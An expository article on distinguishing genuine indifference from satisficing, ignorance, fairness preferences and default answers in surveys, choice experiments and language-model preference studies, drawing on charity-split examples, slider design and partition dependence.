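# Telling indifference apart from default answers in surveys, experiments and language models

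## What an even answer can mean

In surveys and choice experiments, an even answer is any answer that favours neither of two options. Suppose a survey asks a woman to divide $100 between two charities, a food bank and an animal shelter, and she writes $50 for each. She might have done so because she values the two equally, because she could not weigh hungry families against abandoned dogs, because she had never heard of either charity, or because she wanted to reach the next page. Economists, philosophers and survey researchers have worked on telling such cases apart for decades. Researchers now face the same problem with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they question them in much the same way.

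Even splits are common when a survey offers them as an option. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, studied how donors choose between a personal favourite and a charity that experts recommend. Their initial survey, summarised in Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent*, asked 895 people how they would donate a hypothetical $100. When participants had to give the whole sum to one charity, 18 percent chose the effective one. When they could also divide the money equally, 51.6 percent did so. In one set-up, Caviola and Greene told participants that experts consider the recommended charity, a deworming programme, about 100 times as effective as typical charities. A donor who believed that and still split the money presumably did not think the two charities do equal good.

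### Six states behind the same $50

*Indifference* means the respondent has compared the options and values them equally. A shopper offered two cartons of the same milk with the same date is indifferent between them.

*Incomparability* means that the respondent ranks neither option above the other and does not hold them equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and "equally good" seems wrong too. Economists speak here of incomplete preferences or indecisiveness, others of a preferential gap. (The encyclopedia's own word is "incommensurable"; it keeps "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds at all.)

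A respondent may also have no opinion or estimate to report, like a diner who has to pick between two dishes on a menu she cannot read. This is *not knowing*, and it can feel a lot like incomparability. The difference is that more information would help someone who doesn't know, as a translated menu would help the diner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that a person could close in exactly one way, through observation or reflection, from gaps that nothing resolves. Its example of the second kind is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Learning more about pandas probably wouldn't help her decide.

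*Satisficing* is giving an acceptable answer to save the effort of working out the best one. For example, a respondent satisfices by answering "$50 each" because it seems good enough, without looking for a better answer.

Other people want the even split for its own sake. A parent who cuts a cake into equal halves for two children need not have any view about which child would enjoy it more. Sharps and Schroeder's *The Preference for Distributed Helping* reports nine experiments with 3,016 participants and finds a general preference for spreading help over several people in need, because spreading felt procedurally fairer than giving everything to one. *Spreading the Wealth*, an article about this research in Behavioral Scientist, adds that donors who care about a fair process will tend to give each requester the same amount even if one of them ends up with more money overall. This *positive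 preference for equal treatment* is real, and fairly strong in some people, but it is a preference about how to divide the money rather than about the charities.

Last, a *default answer* comes from habit, format or position and stays the same when the value of the options changes. A respondent who leaves an on-screen slider in the middle, where it started, has given one. Satisficing differs because the respondent still has a standard, however low, and will change her answer once the even answer falls below it. If she learns that one of the charities is a fraud, she will probably stop writing $50.

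More than one of these six explanations can apply to the same respondent. Indifference, incomparability and not knowing concern what a person thinks of the two options, while satisficing and default answers concern how she came to answer, so a person who knows nothing about either charity may well satisfice too. *Indecision Modeling (2020)*, which builds numerical models of indecision, collects further reasons from psychology that could be added to the list: people hesitate when the difference between two options is too small to notice, when neither is good enough, and when both are so attractive that giving one up is painful.

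### Preference, completeness and transitivity

The notation A ≻ B means that the respondent strictly prefers A to B, so she judges A to be better, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that she judges A to be at least as good as B, which covers both cases. Strict preference is then A ≽ B without B ≽ A, and indifference is A ≽ B together with B ≽ A.

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so one of A ≻ B, A ~ B and B ≻ A always holds. Completeness rules out incomparability, where neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. It allows indifference, so a respondent who answers "equal" to every question may have complete preferences.

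Preferences are *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. If someone likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, she likes tea at least as much as cocoa. Indifference is then transitive too, but real people's answers can violate this. The *Preferences* entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker will call any two neighbouring cups equal. Yet she may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup at one end to the sweetest at the other. Each "equal" is an honest report of what she could taste, but together they imply that she is indifferent between the two end cups, which contradicts her preference.

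Let (50, 50) stand for $50 to each charity and (100, 0) for everything to the food bank. A respondent who wants equal treatment prefers the even split, so (50, 50) ≻ (100, 0) and (50, 50) ≻ (0, 100). If a respondent cares only about how much good the money does, and thinks a dollar does the same good at either charity, all the divisions are tied, so (100, 0) ~ (50, 50) ~ (0, 100). Counting in whole dollars, she has 101 equally good answers, so something other than indifference must explain why she chose (50, 50).

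A donor may also split her money evenly without valuing the two charities equally as wholes. In a paper on how donors choose charities, Null infers that a donor who gives to several at once expects the same *marginal* utility from each, meaning the same value from the last dollar. If x dollars to the food bank produce value u(x) and the remaining dollars to the shelter produce v(100 − x), the best division is where u′(x) = v′(100 − x), provided each further dollar to a charity adds less value than the one before. That point can be x = 50 even when u(50) is far larger than v(50). If such a donor had to lose one charity, she would much rather lose the shelter than the food bank.

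### Four forms of even answer

An even answer can be a *stated tie*, when the respondent ticks "equal" or "no preference". It can be a *midpoint*, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, or 50% when the question asks for a probability. It can be an *even split* of money or time. It can also be *choice frequencies near one half*, when the respondent is asked the same question many times and picks each of two options about half the time.

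Unlike the other forms, even choice frequencies appear only when a researcher adds up several choices, and they can appear when nobody is indifferent. If 50 people strictly prefer tea and 50 strictly prefer coffee, each drink is chosen exactly half the time. The same happens with one person who wants coffee every morning and tea every evening, if the researcher ignores the time of day.

Averaging over question formats can also produce an even result. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing one trait of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, shifts a language model's choices on an unrelated matter, such as the colour of a phone case. If the change raises the chance of the orange case by 30 percentage points when orange comes first and lowers it by 30 when orange comes second, the average shift is zero. Ren and colleagues therefore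 compute the size of the shift separately for each ordering and labelling, and only then take the average.

Ren and colleagues point out that a user who is indifferent between a tangerine case and a pewter one need not pick each half the time. She may always take the nearer one. People who do alternate may be doing so on purpose. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomisation in its experiment to indifference, incomplete preferences, and hedging, in which a person mixes options to protect against a bad outcome.

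### The identification problem

Since each of the six states can produce the same answer, the answer alone cannot identify the state. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how little one learns. For indifference against not knowing, it reads:

P(indifferent | even) / P(not knowing | even) = [P(even | indifferent) / P(even | not knowing)] × [P(indifferent) / P(not knowing)]

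The last bracket is what the researcher believed beforehand. If indifferent and ignorant respondents are about equally likely to write $50 each, the bracket before it is close to 1, and her belief barely changes. A larger sample does not help, because the additional answers are just as uninformative.

So a test has to change the question in a way that would make respondents in different states react differently. Raising the sum from $100 to $200 doesn't do this, since respondents in all six states could still split it evenly, at $100 each.

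One way to remove the even answer is a *forced choice*, which requires the respondent to pick one option and offers no "equal" or "don't know". This yields tidy data, but it hides the states behind an even answer instead of separating them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that an indecisive person who must choose between x and y will choose one of them, and that a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice. Economists who infer preferences from choices have often avoided this problem by assuming that preferences are complete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that the classical theory of revealed preference makes this assumption and so allows no incommensurability. If a consumer ranks neither of two baskets above the other, say 3 apples and 4 oranges against 1 apple and 7 oranges, the theory has to place both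 on the same indifference curve.

The interpretation of the charity survey depends heavily on such assumptions. If everyone who split evenly was indifferent, and indifferent people flip a coin when they have to pick one charity, coin flips alone would have led about 26 percent of a comparable group to pick the effective charity. Only 18 percent did. This suggests that many of the splitters preferred their favourite, provided that indifferent donors do flip coins. If they instead choose the more familiar charity, the splitters could all have been indifferent.

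Studies of language models also usually force a choice, and some make the model act on it, which gives the choice something like a stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)*, the model names its chosen task on the first line and must then carry it out, but it still can't report a tie. *Mind the Gap (2026)* let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and many did so often enough for the paper to conclude that forced pairs frequently mask uncertainty or indifference.

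### Two cases where the difference matters

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example from welfare analysis, the study of which policies leave people better off. A community must choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna strictly prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each person may name only one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one. Anna is worse off than she would have been with the trees, and nobody is better off. If people may name every project they consider best, the trees win by three votes to two.

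Suppose instead that Basel and Cora are indecisive. Gerasimou suggests that the policy maker might do better to delay and inform them first. This would help people who lack facts about trees and playgrounds, but it will help less in a case like the pyramids and pandas.

The other case concerns the values of a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *sampling*, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.52 and "B" 0.48, asking the question 100 separate times will produce about 52 As. A setting called temperature controls the draw. When it is zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same model will answer "A" all 100 times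 and a near tie will look like a unanimous preference. Researchers can count repeated samples or, where they have access to the model's internals, read the probabilities directly.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such counts to measure what 23 language models value. They showed each model pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked in both orders and pooled the results. To these frequencies they fitted a formula in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

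P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. The formula therefore treats a choice frequency of one half as equal utility, μ(x) = μ(y), whatever produced it. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome exactly half the time once the two orders were pooled, so the formula would assign the outcomes equal utility. Mazeika and colleagues also treat increasing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, although a respondent with complete preferences can be indifferent between any number of outcomes.

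Default answers cannot explain all of Mazeika and colleagues' data. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), and a single utility scale predicted most choices well. A model that always replied "A" would show no preferences to put on a scale. Pairs in which each outcome is chosen about half the time are harder to interpret, and some of the paper's best-known results concern such pairs. The paper reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate by fitting a utility curve to different numbers of lives in each country and finding the quantities at which the two utilities are equal. At those quantities, the formula gives a choice frequency of one half, so calling the result an exchange rate assumes that one half means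 indifference.

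## Satisficing and default answers in surveys

Much of the survey research on even answers builds on a theory that the psychologist Jon Krosnick published in 1991. According to Krosnick, many respondents have a view they could report but do not make the effort to find it.

### Krosnick's theory

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides that work into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, uses them to form a judgement, and turns the judgement into an answer. The woman with $100 has to decide whether the question is about where the money would do most good or which charity she likes better. She then has to recall what food banks and animal shelters do, weigh the two, and settle on a dollar figure for each.

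Krosnick calls a respondent who does all of this carefully an optimizer. He calls the alternative "satisficing", a word he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In *weak satisficing*, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly and gives the first answer that seems acceptable. In *strong satisficing*, the respondent skips retrieval and judgement and looks to the question itself for an answer that will seem reasonable.

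Krosnick lists several forms of satisficing. A weak satisficer picks the first acceptable option on a list, or agrees with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. A strong satisficer may say that things should stay as they are, give every item in a list the same rating, say "don't know", or flip a *mental coin*, choosing at random among the answers offered.

Some of the satisficing strategies on Krosnick's list produce even answers. A respondent who rates every charity 5 out of 7 appears to value them all equally. Respondents who flip a mental coin between two options will choose each about half the time. Krosnick was writing about attitude questions, so his list doesn't include splitting money evenly, but an even split suits a strong satisficer because halving $100 takes no thought about food banks or shelters, and nobody will find the result odd. Weak satisficing can instead produce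 uneven answers. Someone who takes the first acceptable option will give everything to the food bank if it is listed first.

Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely. The question may be difficult, for instance because the wording is long or because it asks about events years ago. The respondent may have little ability to answer it, because she has limited schooling or has never thought about the subject. She may also lack motivation, because the topic bores her, she doubts that the survey matters, or she has already answered sixty questions. Krosnick expects these conditions to reinforce one another, so a difficult question should cause the most satisficing among respondents who are tired or less able.

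### A test based on effort

All three conditions affect how hard a respondent works, and a researcher can often change them without changing the two options. A woman who values the food bank and the shelter equally should still value them equally on page 30 of the questionnaire. A woman who writes "$50 each" to save effort should do so more often on page 30 than on page 2. Equal splits that come from satisficing should therefore become more common with difficulty and fatigue and less common with motivation, while those that come from indifference should stay equally common.

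A made-up example shows how much such a test can establish. A researcher asks the charity question early in the survey for a random half of the respondents and late for the other half. Early on, 20 percent split the money evenly; late in the survey, 32 percent do. Let q be the share who would split evenly if everyone worked out an answer, let s be the share who satisfice, and assume for now that all satisficers split evenly. The share who do *not* split evenly is then

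(1 − s)(1 − q)

which is 0.80 early and 0.68 late. If q is the same in both halves, dividing one by the other gives (1 − s_late) / (1 − s_early) = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. Since s_early cannot be below zero, s_late must be at least 0.15. At least 15 percent of the late respondents satisficed, and if some satisficers flip coins or take the first option instead of splitting, the true figure is higher. The test reveals much less about the early group. Its 20 percent could all be indifferent, or could all be people who satisficed from the start.

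A manipulation can break the assumption that q stays the same. Making the *options* harder to compare can also create incomparability and ignorance, so it is safer to make the wording harder while keeping the content, say by putting the same facts into longer sentences. Changing the question's position in the survey is a cleaner manipulation, but the questions between the early and late positions should have nothing to do with either charity. Thirty questions about pets, for example, may well change what people think of the animal shelter. To raise motivation, the researcher can announce that a real donation will follow each answer. People will then probably think harder, but some may also split the money more often, as a hedge or to appear fair.

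Researchers cannot assign ability at random, and people with more schooling may like different charities. The interaction between schooling and question position helps separate ability from taste. Krosnick's theory predicts that moving the question to the end will increase the number of even answers most among people with less schooling. A fixed difference in taste between the two groups would not produce that pattern, because it would be the same wherever the question appeared.

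If the even answers do not increase, the researcher still cannot conclude that they come from indifference, because someone who halves sums of money out of habit will do it whether fresh or tired.

### Offering or withholding "no opinion"

The longest dispute over satisficing is about whether a question should offer a "no opinion" or "don't know" option. Many experienced survey researchers thought it should, because people with no opinion will otherwise make one up, perhaps by ticking the midpoint or choosing at random. They expected the option to remove these people from the data. Satisficing theory suggests instead that the option gives people who do have an opinion an easy way to avoid working it out.

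Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, compared the two views with nine experiments in three household surveys, in which only some respondents saw a "no opinion" option. People with little education were the most likely to choose it. Respondents also chose it more often when they answered secretly rather than aloud, when the question came late in the survey, and when they put little effort into their answers.

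Krosnick and colleagues then examined the quality of the opinions people gave. If a "no opinion" option screens out people who would otherwise answer at random, withholding it should make the data noisier. Suppose that respondents with real opinions give the same answer in two interviews 90 percent of the time, and that people without opinions flip a coin each time and so repeat themselves 50 percent of the time. If the second group makes up a fifth of the sample, overall consistency falls from 90 percent to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent. In the actual data, however, answers were as consistent over time without the option as with it, and as sensitive to a deliberate change in the question. This suggests that many of the people who would have said "no opinion" had something to report.

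Some of these findings support the theory better than others. People with less education may know less about many policy issues, so their preference for "no opinion" fits both views. The effect of secrecy also fits both, since people may find it easier to admit ignorance when no interviewer is listening. The position effect is harder to explain on the older view, because people do not lose their opinions during a survey.

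McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, tested the older view by comparing the reliability of answers, meaning how free they are of random error. In two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, they randomly assigned people to questions with or without a filter for those who had no opinion. The filters did not clearly improve reliability.

By the 2010s most researchers saw the "don't know" option mainly as an invitation to satisfice. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that this conclusion needs another look. It accepts that respondents may satisfice, particularly on certain issues, but notes that the 2002 results come from face-to-face and telephone interviews held around 1990. Both sides could be right about different questions. A "don't know" option may mainly save respondents effort on a topic like taxes, where most people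 have some view, but mainly let them answer honestly about an obscure trade rule.

A "don't know" option also can't show by itself why people give even answers. Suppose that 30 percent of respondents split $100 evenly between two charities when the survey has no "don't know" box, and only 20 percent do when it has one. The ten-point drop could come from people who know nothing about the charities, or from people who found ticking the box even quicker than writing 50 twice. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to combine the box with a change in effort, for example by offering it early in the survey to some respondents and late to others. The 20 percent who still split evenly are not necessarily indifferent either, since people can still satisfice by splitting evenly when the box is there.

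### Identical answers and attention checks

Researchers also look for careless respondents directly. Questionnaires often present a grid, with one item per row and the same scale across the top. A respondent who ticks the same column all the way down is *straightlining*, the most visible form of the identical rating Krosnick described. Software can count each respondent's longest run of identical answers and flag anyone whose run exceeds a limit.

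Suppose a grid asks for ratings of ten charities from 1 to 7, and a man answers 4 every time. If people chose 4 for each charity 30 percent of the time, independently, ten in a row would happen about six times in a million. His answers are therefore unlikely to be chance, but he may have been careless or may think all ten charities are about equally good, in which case his ratings would not be independent. Counting identical answers also misses people who avoid effort in less regular ways, such as ticking 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 or clicking at random. It can't be used when a survey contains only one question about the two charities.

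Adding a charity that the survey describes as a known fraud can help, because anyone who is rating the charities at all should give it a low rating. A respondent who gives it a 4 like the others was probably not reading. If he gives it a 1, he notices large differences, but he may still have used 4 for every charity that seemed respectable.

An *attention check* works on a similar principle. It is a question that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, such as a grid row labelled "tick 2 here". Researchers often discard the answers of people who fail. But passing only shows that a respondent read that particular line. The check tests the first of the four steps, not retrieval or judgement, so a satisficer who reads every word of the question and writes "$50 each" can still pass. Someone who passes on page 2 may also have stopped reading by page 12.

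Failing an attention check is also ambiguous, because a woman who skims a paragraph of instructions may still know exactly which charity she prefers. If the people who fail are younger or less educated, discarding them also changes whose opinions the survey represents. Reporting the share of even answers both with and without them is therefore useful. If the share is the same, the even answers do not come mainly from people who skipped the reading, though they may still come from people who read the question and gave it little thought.

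### Sliders that start in the middle

Some midpoint answers come from the design of the survey form. In many web surveys, respondents answer by dragging a handle along a line, and designers often start the handle at the midpoint because this looks neutral. Liu and Conrad's *Where Should I Start?* tested the effect of the starting position in four experiments, with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. On 101-point scales, such as a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, starting the handle at 25, 50, 75 or 100 made significantly more people choose that number. On 21-point and 7-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect.

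The difference may have to do with how far people would have to move from the midpoint. Someone whose feeling is about 53 may not bother to drag a handle away from 50, whereas on a 7-point scale the nearest alternative is a noticeably different answer. If so, some of the people who leave the handle alone are only a few points off. Others presumably haven't given a meaningful answer, but both groups are recorded as 50.

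The remedy is to start the slider's handle at a random position. Suppose that 30 percent of respondents answer 50 when the handle starts there, and 18 percent do when it starts at 25. Then about 12 percent of respondents answered 50 because the handle started there. The 18 percent had to drag the handle to 50, so they didn't just leave it where it started, though they may still have satisficed by dragging it to the middle.

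Another solution is to hide the handle until the respondent clicks on the line, so there is no starting position to leave it in. *Where Should I Start?* found that few people then skipped the question on the 7- and 21-point scales, but more did on the 101-point scales. Some of the people who skipped might have left a visible handle at its default of 50. If so, the blank is an improvement because it won't be mistaken for indifference.

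In *Re-examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues describe earlier research in which people sometimes took the visual middle of a scale to be the typical answer. They used eye-tracking to revisit an experiment that changed where answers such as "don't know" stood in relation to the others. With five ordinary answers, the third is in the middle. Adding "don't know" and "no opinion" directly below moves the visual middle to the fourth answer, which leans to one side of the issue. Respondents who go for the visual middle will then choose the fourth answer, while those with a moderate opinion should still choose the third.

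Default answers can fall at the end of a scale as well as in the middle. Consumers tend to give five stars by default, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about research on sliders. The article also describes people who swiped the slider straight to one end, which the researchers called "whipping". These people seem to know their answer at once, so a quick, crude movement can still express a real opinion.

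### Dividing equally over whatever is listed

When people divide something among several options, they often give each about the same amount. The encyclopedia entry *Naive allocation* gives the example of investors who put equal amounts into each investment on offer. In a 2001 study of retirement saving, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that people whose plan listed more stock funds tended to put more of their savings into stocks. A saver who divides her money equally among five funds will hold mostly stocks if four are stock funds, and mostly bonds if four are bond funds, whatever she thinks about risk.

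Psychologists use the term *partition dependence* for the wider effect, in which people allocate different amounts to the same options depending on how the form groups them. Fox, Ratner and Lieb demonstrated it in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (2005). In one of their studies, people divided hypothetical donations among one international fund and four local ones. The international fund received an average of 21 percent when all five funds were in one list, and 55 percent when the form grouped the four local funds under the heading "local", according to *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020). It would have received 20 percent if people had divided the money equally among the five funds, and 50 percent if they had divided it equally between the international fund and the local group.

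The two steps in the grouped version are a possible weakness. Respondents first divided 100 percent between the international fund and the local group, then divided another 100 percent among the local funds. In Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), which assesses a plan to repeat the study, the reviewer Leonardo Cohen worried that most people would not understand that the second 100 percent represented only the local group's share of the first. That could spoil the figures for the individual local funds. It matters less for the international fund, because respondents set its share in the first step.

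Xing and colleagues repeated another study by Fox and colleagues, in which students advised a university on how to distribute financial aid across six bands of family income. One version divided incomes up to $75,000 into five bands and put all higher incomes in the sixth. The other put incomes up to $75,000 in one band and divided higher incomes into five. The researchers told participants they could give 0 or 100 percent of the aid to any band. In the replication, with 121 participants at Wesleyan University, families earning $75,000 or less received 94.7 percent of the aid in the first version and 49.4 percent in the second. The original results were 95.9 and 47.7 percent.

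The researchers had expected a weaker effect at Wesleyan, where financial aid was hotly debated and more than half of the participants received it. In a second experiment, with 98 people, they made it plain that the bands were arbitrary by showing everyone both versions side by side and using odd or even student numbers to decide which one each person filled in. The shares were still 93.0 and 51.7 percent, and aid recipients were as susceptible as everyone else.

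In both versions, these participants gave the poorest band the most instead of splitting evenly six ways, which would have given the poorer families 83 percent in one version and 17 percent in the other. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe a general bias towards allocating money, choices and beliefs evenly. Xing and colleagues explain the resulting answers as a compromise between this bias and people's actual preferences.

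The effect does not appear everywhere. Fox and colleagues found it weaker among people with relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. Xing and colleagues report three failed attempts to reproduce an original result in which the way candies were spread over bowls seemed to influence which ones people took. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) found the expected effect of grouping on probability judgements in a question about the weather, partial support for it in one about sport, and no support in one about business. Overall, the evidence is good for dividing money and weaker for picking items and judging probabilities.

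### The regrouping test

Partition dependence can show whether an even split between two charities is a default answer. Respondents are randomly assigned to groups. One group sees two lines, "food bank" and "animal shelter", and a second sees three, "food bank, meals for children", "food bank, groceries for pensioners" and "animal shelter". Respondents who divide the money equally over the lines give the food bank 50 percent in the first group and 67 percent in the second, whereas those who want the two charities to receive the same amount write 25, 25 and 50 in the second. A third group should see the shelter on two lines instead, in case extra detail makes a charity more attractive.

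| Respondent | Food bank's share, one line each | Food bank on two lines | Shelter on two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides equally over the lines | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| Wants both charities to receive the same | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Thinks 50 does more good than any other division | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Likes to support many different projects | 50 | above 50 | below 50 |
| Is indifferent between all divisions | any | any | any |

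If people compromise between a preferred share p and equal division over the lines, a simple model of their answer is

share = (1 − w) × p + w × (lines for the food bank / all lines)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal division. Suppose the food bank receives 60 percent on average when it has two lines and 42 percent when the shelter has two. The preference term is the same in both formats and cancels, leaving 18 = w × (66.7 − 33.3), so w is 0.54. Putting this back into the formula gives a preferred share p of about 52 percent. On this reading the listing does about half the work, and what remains is close to an even split.

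With only averages, however, a weight of 0.54 could mean either that everyone moved about halfway, or that roughly half the respondents moved all the way and the rest did not move. Only the individual answers can distinguish these cases. In the second case, many people will write 33, 33 and 34, and many others 25, 25 and 50.

The formula can also fail. For the first experiment by Xing and colleagues, it gives w = 0.68 and an impossible preferred share for the poorer families of about 119 percent. Those participants evidently did not give equal division the same weight in both versions. Even if they wanted all the aid to go to families earning $75,000 or less, the formula gives equal division a weight of 0.32 in the first version, where those families had five bands, and 0.61 in the second, where they had one. It is safer to treat w as a rough measure of how much the listing matters than as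 a fixed trait of the respondents.

A move from 50 towards 67 shows that the original 50 did not come from a firm view about how much each *charity* should receive, because a donor with such a view can still express it on three lines. But the move does not show that the respondent values the charities differently, or that she failed to think about them. If she is indifferent and cares only about how much good the money does, all divisions are equally good by her own standards, so she has no reason to resist the default of putting an equal amount on each line. That default gives 50 on a form with two lines and 67 on a form with three.

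Respondents may have other good reasons to change the split. A person who believes in equal treatment may apply it to programmes instead of charities, so that children, pensioners and dogs each receive a third. Someone else may learn from the extra line that the food bank serves two different groups, and now think it deserves more. The researcher can reduce this second problem by describing both programmes to everyone and changing only the number of boxes to fill in.

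If the share stays at 50, the respondent is probably not dividing the money equally over the lines, but she may still be halving it between charities without thinking. To tell her apart from someone who is indifferent, researchers need to change what the options are worth. Null did this in *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving* with more than 200 real donors, by matching gifts to different charities at different rates. A donor who was indifferent between two charities and wanted to do the most good would have given everything to the one with the higher match. Most donors kept giving to several charities with similar missions even when the rates differed, and so gave up matching money. That behaviour is inconsistent with pure indifference, but consistent with either a default or a real preference for variety.

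## Middle and fifty-fifty answers from people who do not know

People who split their money evenly out of habit may still know which charity they prefer. Others give an even answer because they have no view to report. Early experiments could not show how many people do this. Researchers offered a middle answer to only some respondents, and more people chose the middle when it was offered. That would happen whether those people were neutral, unwilling to think or ignorant. A more direct method is to ask the people who chose the middle what they meant.

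### What "neither agree nor disagree" means

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, did this in face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people across Great Britain. Each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random. The questions were how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. Each question had five answers, with a "neither/nor" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the respondents' card, but interviewers recorded it if someone said it.

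The interviewers then asked everyone who gave a middle answer to explain it. Respondents could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that they had one "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. Those who chose the last option gave reasons in their own words, and coders later sorted these reasons.

| Question | People who chose the middle | No opinion | Opinion in the middle | Unclear |
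|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| GM foods | 289 | 69% | 26% | 5% |

When asked about the European Commission, 29 percent of respondents said "don't know" and 30 percent chose the middle answer. If the people in the middle who turned out to have no opinion are counted as "don't know", that group rises to 52 percent and fewer than 6 percent are neutral.

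Sturgis and colleagues think embarrassment explains much of this. "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is true of someone who has never thought about the European Commission, and it sounds better than admitting ignorance to an interviewer. If so, people who feel they ought to have an opinion should choose the middle answer most often. Among respondents without an opinion on the Commission, 46 percent of those who had picked the middle were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who had immediately said "don't know".

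To test whether the interested respondents were only being cooperative by choosing something from the card, the researchers surveyed a new sample of 2,084 people and showed half of them a card that included "don't know." For the European Commission, the share in the middle hardly changed (24.7 percent without the option, 23.9 percent with it), although "don't know" rose from 24 to 31 percent. The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. So adding the option didn't draw ignorant respondents out of the middle, and it may have encouraged satisficing.

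Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas had earlier used a different follow-up question, asking people in the middle whether they leaned one way or the other. Using those leanings did not make the answers better predictors of related measures, and they concluded that people at the midpoint belonged there. But as Sturgis and colleagues point out, their question could only uncover a hidden preference, not a hidden "don't know".

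The figures of 69 to 84 percent probably overstate the problem for most surveys. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that few people follow to ensure they found respondents without an opinion, and they expect smaller shares on familiar issues. Treating "don't know" as "neutral" would also be a mistake. In an online survey of 1,282 people about student participation, Wetzelhütter (2020, *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*) found that those who choose "don't know" may not have a neutral opinion.

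### "Fifty-fifty" and 50 percent

When surveys ask for the chance of an event as a number from 0 to 100, suspiciously many people answer exactly 50, the midpoint. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined this pattern in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, for which 50 percent is a very odd estimate.

Their explanation is that many of these people think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech can mean "I have no idea", and write down 50% without meaning it as an estimate. Researchers often heard the phrase used this way when they had people think aloud while answering.

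If this is right, the spike at 50 should depend on the format of the question. An open question makes respondents come up with a figure themselves, so they can easily turn the phrase "fifty-fifty" into the number 50. A printed scale shows them that 3 and 85 are also possible answers. In the two studies by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, the spike disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options.

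Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested whether people answer 50 because they do not know. They asked 1,020 respondents to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents said they did not know more often after answering 50 than after giving another number. People with little education or weak number skills gave more 50s, and their greater tendency to say they did not know accounted for the difference.

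The study also compared the estimates with facts about the respondents. An old or ill person should on average report a higher chance of dying than a young and healthy one. Estimates that people had explained as meaning "don't know" were less closely related to age, diseases and visits to specialists. This is better evidence than the explanations alone, because it shows that these estimates contained less information.

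### How much an explicit scale helps

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) repeated the comparison of formats with a much larger sample, 5,366 members of a Dutch panel. Each person answered up to eighteen questions, two about tomorrow's weather and the rest about dying, flu and heart disease. A random third typed a number, another third clicked on a line from 0 to 100, and the rest clicked on a line that then magnified the area around the click.

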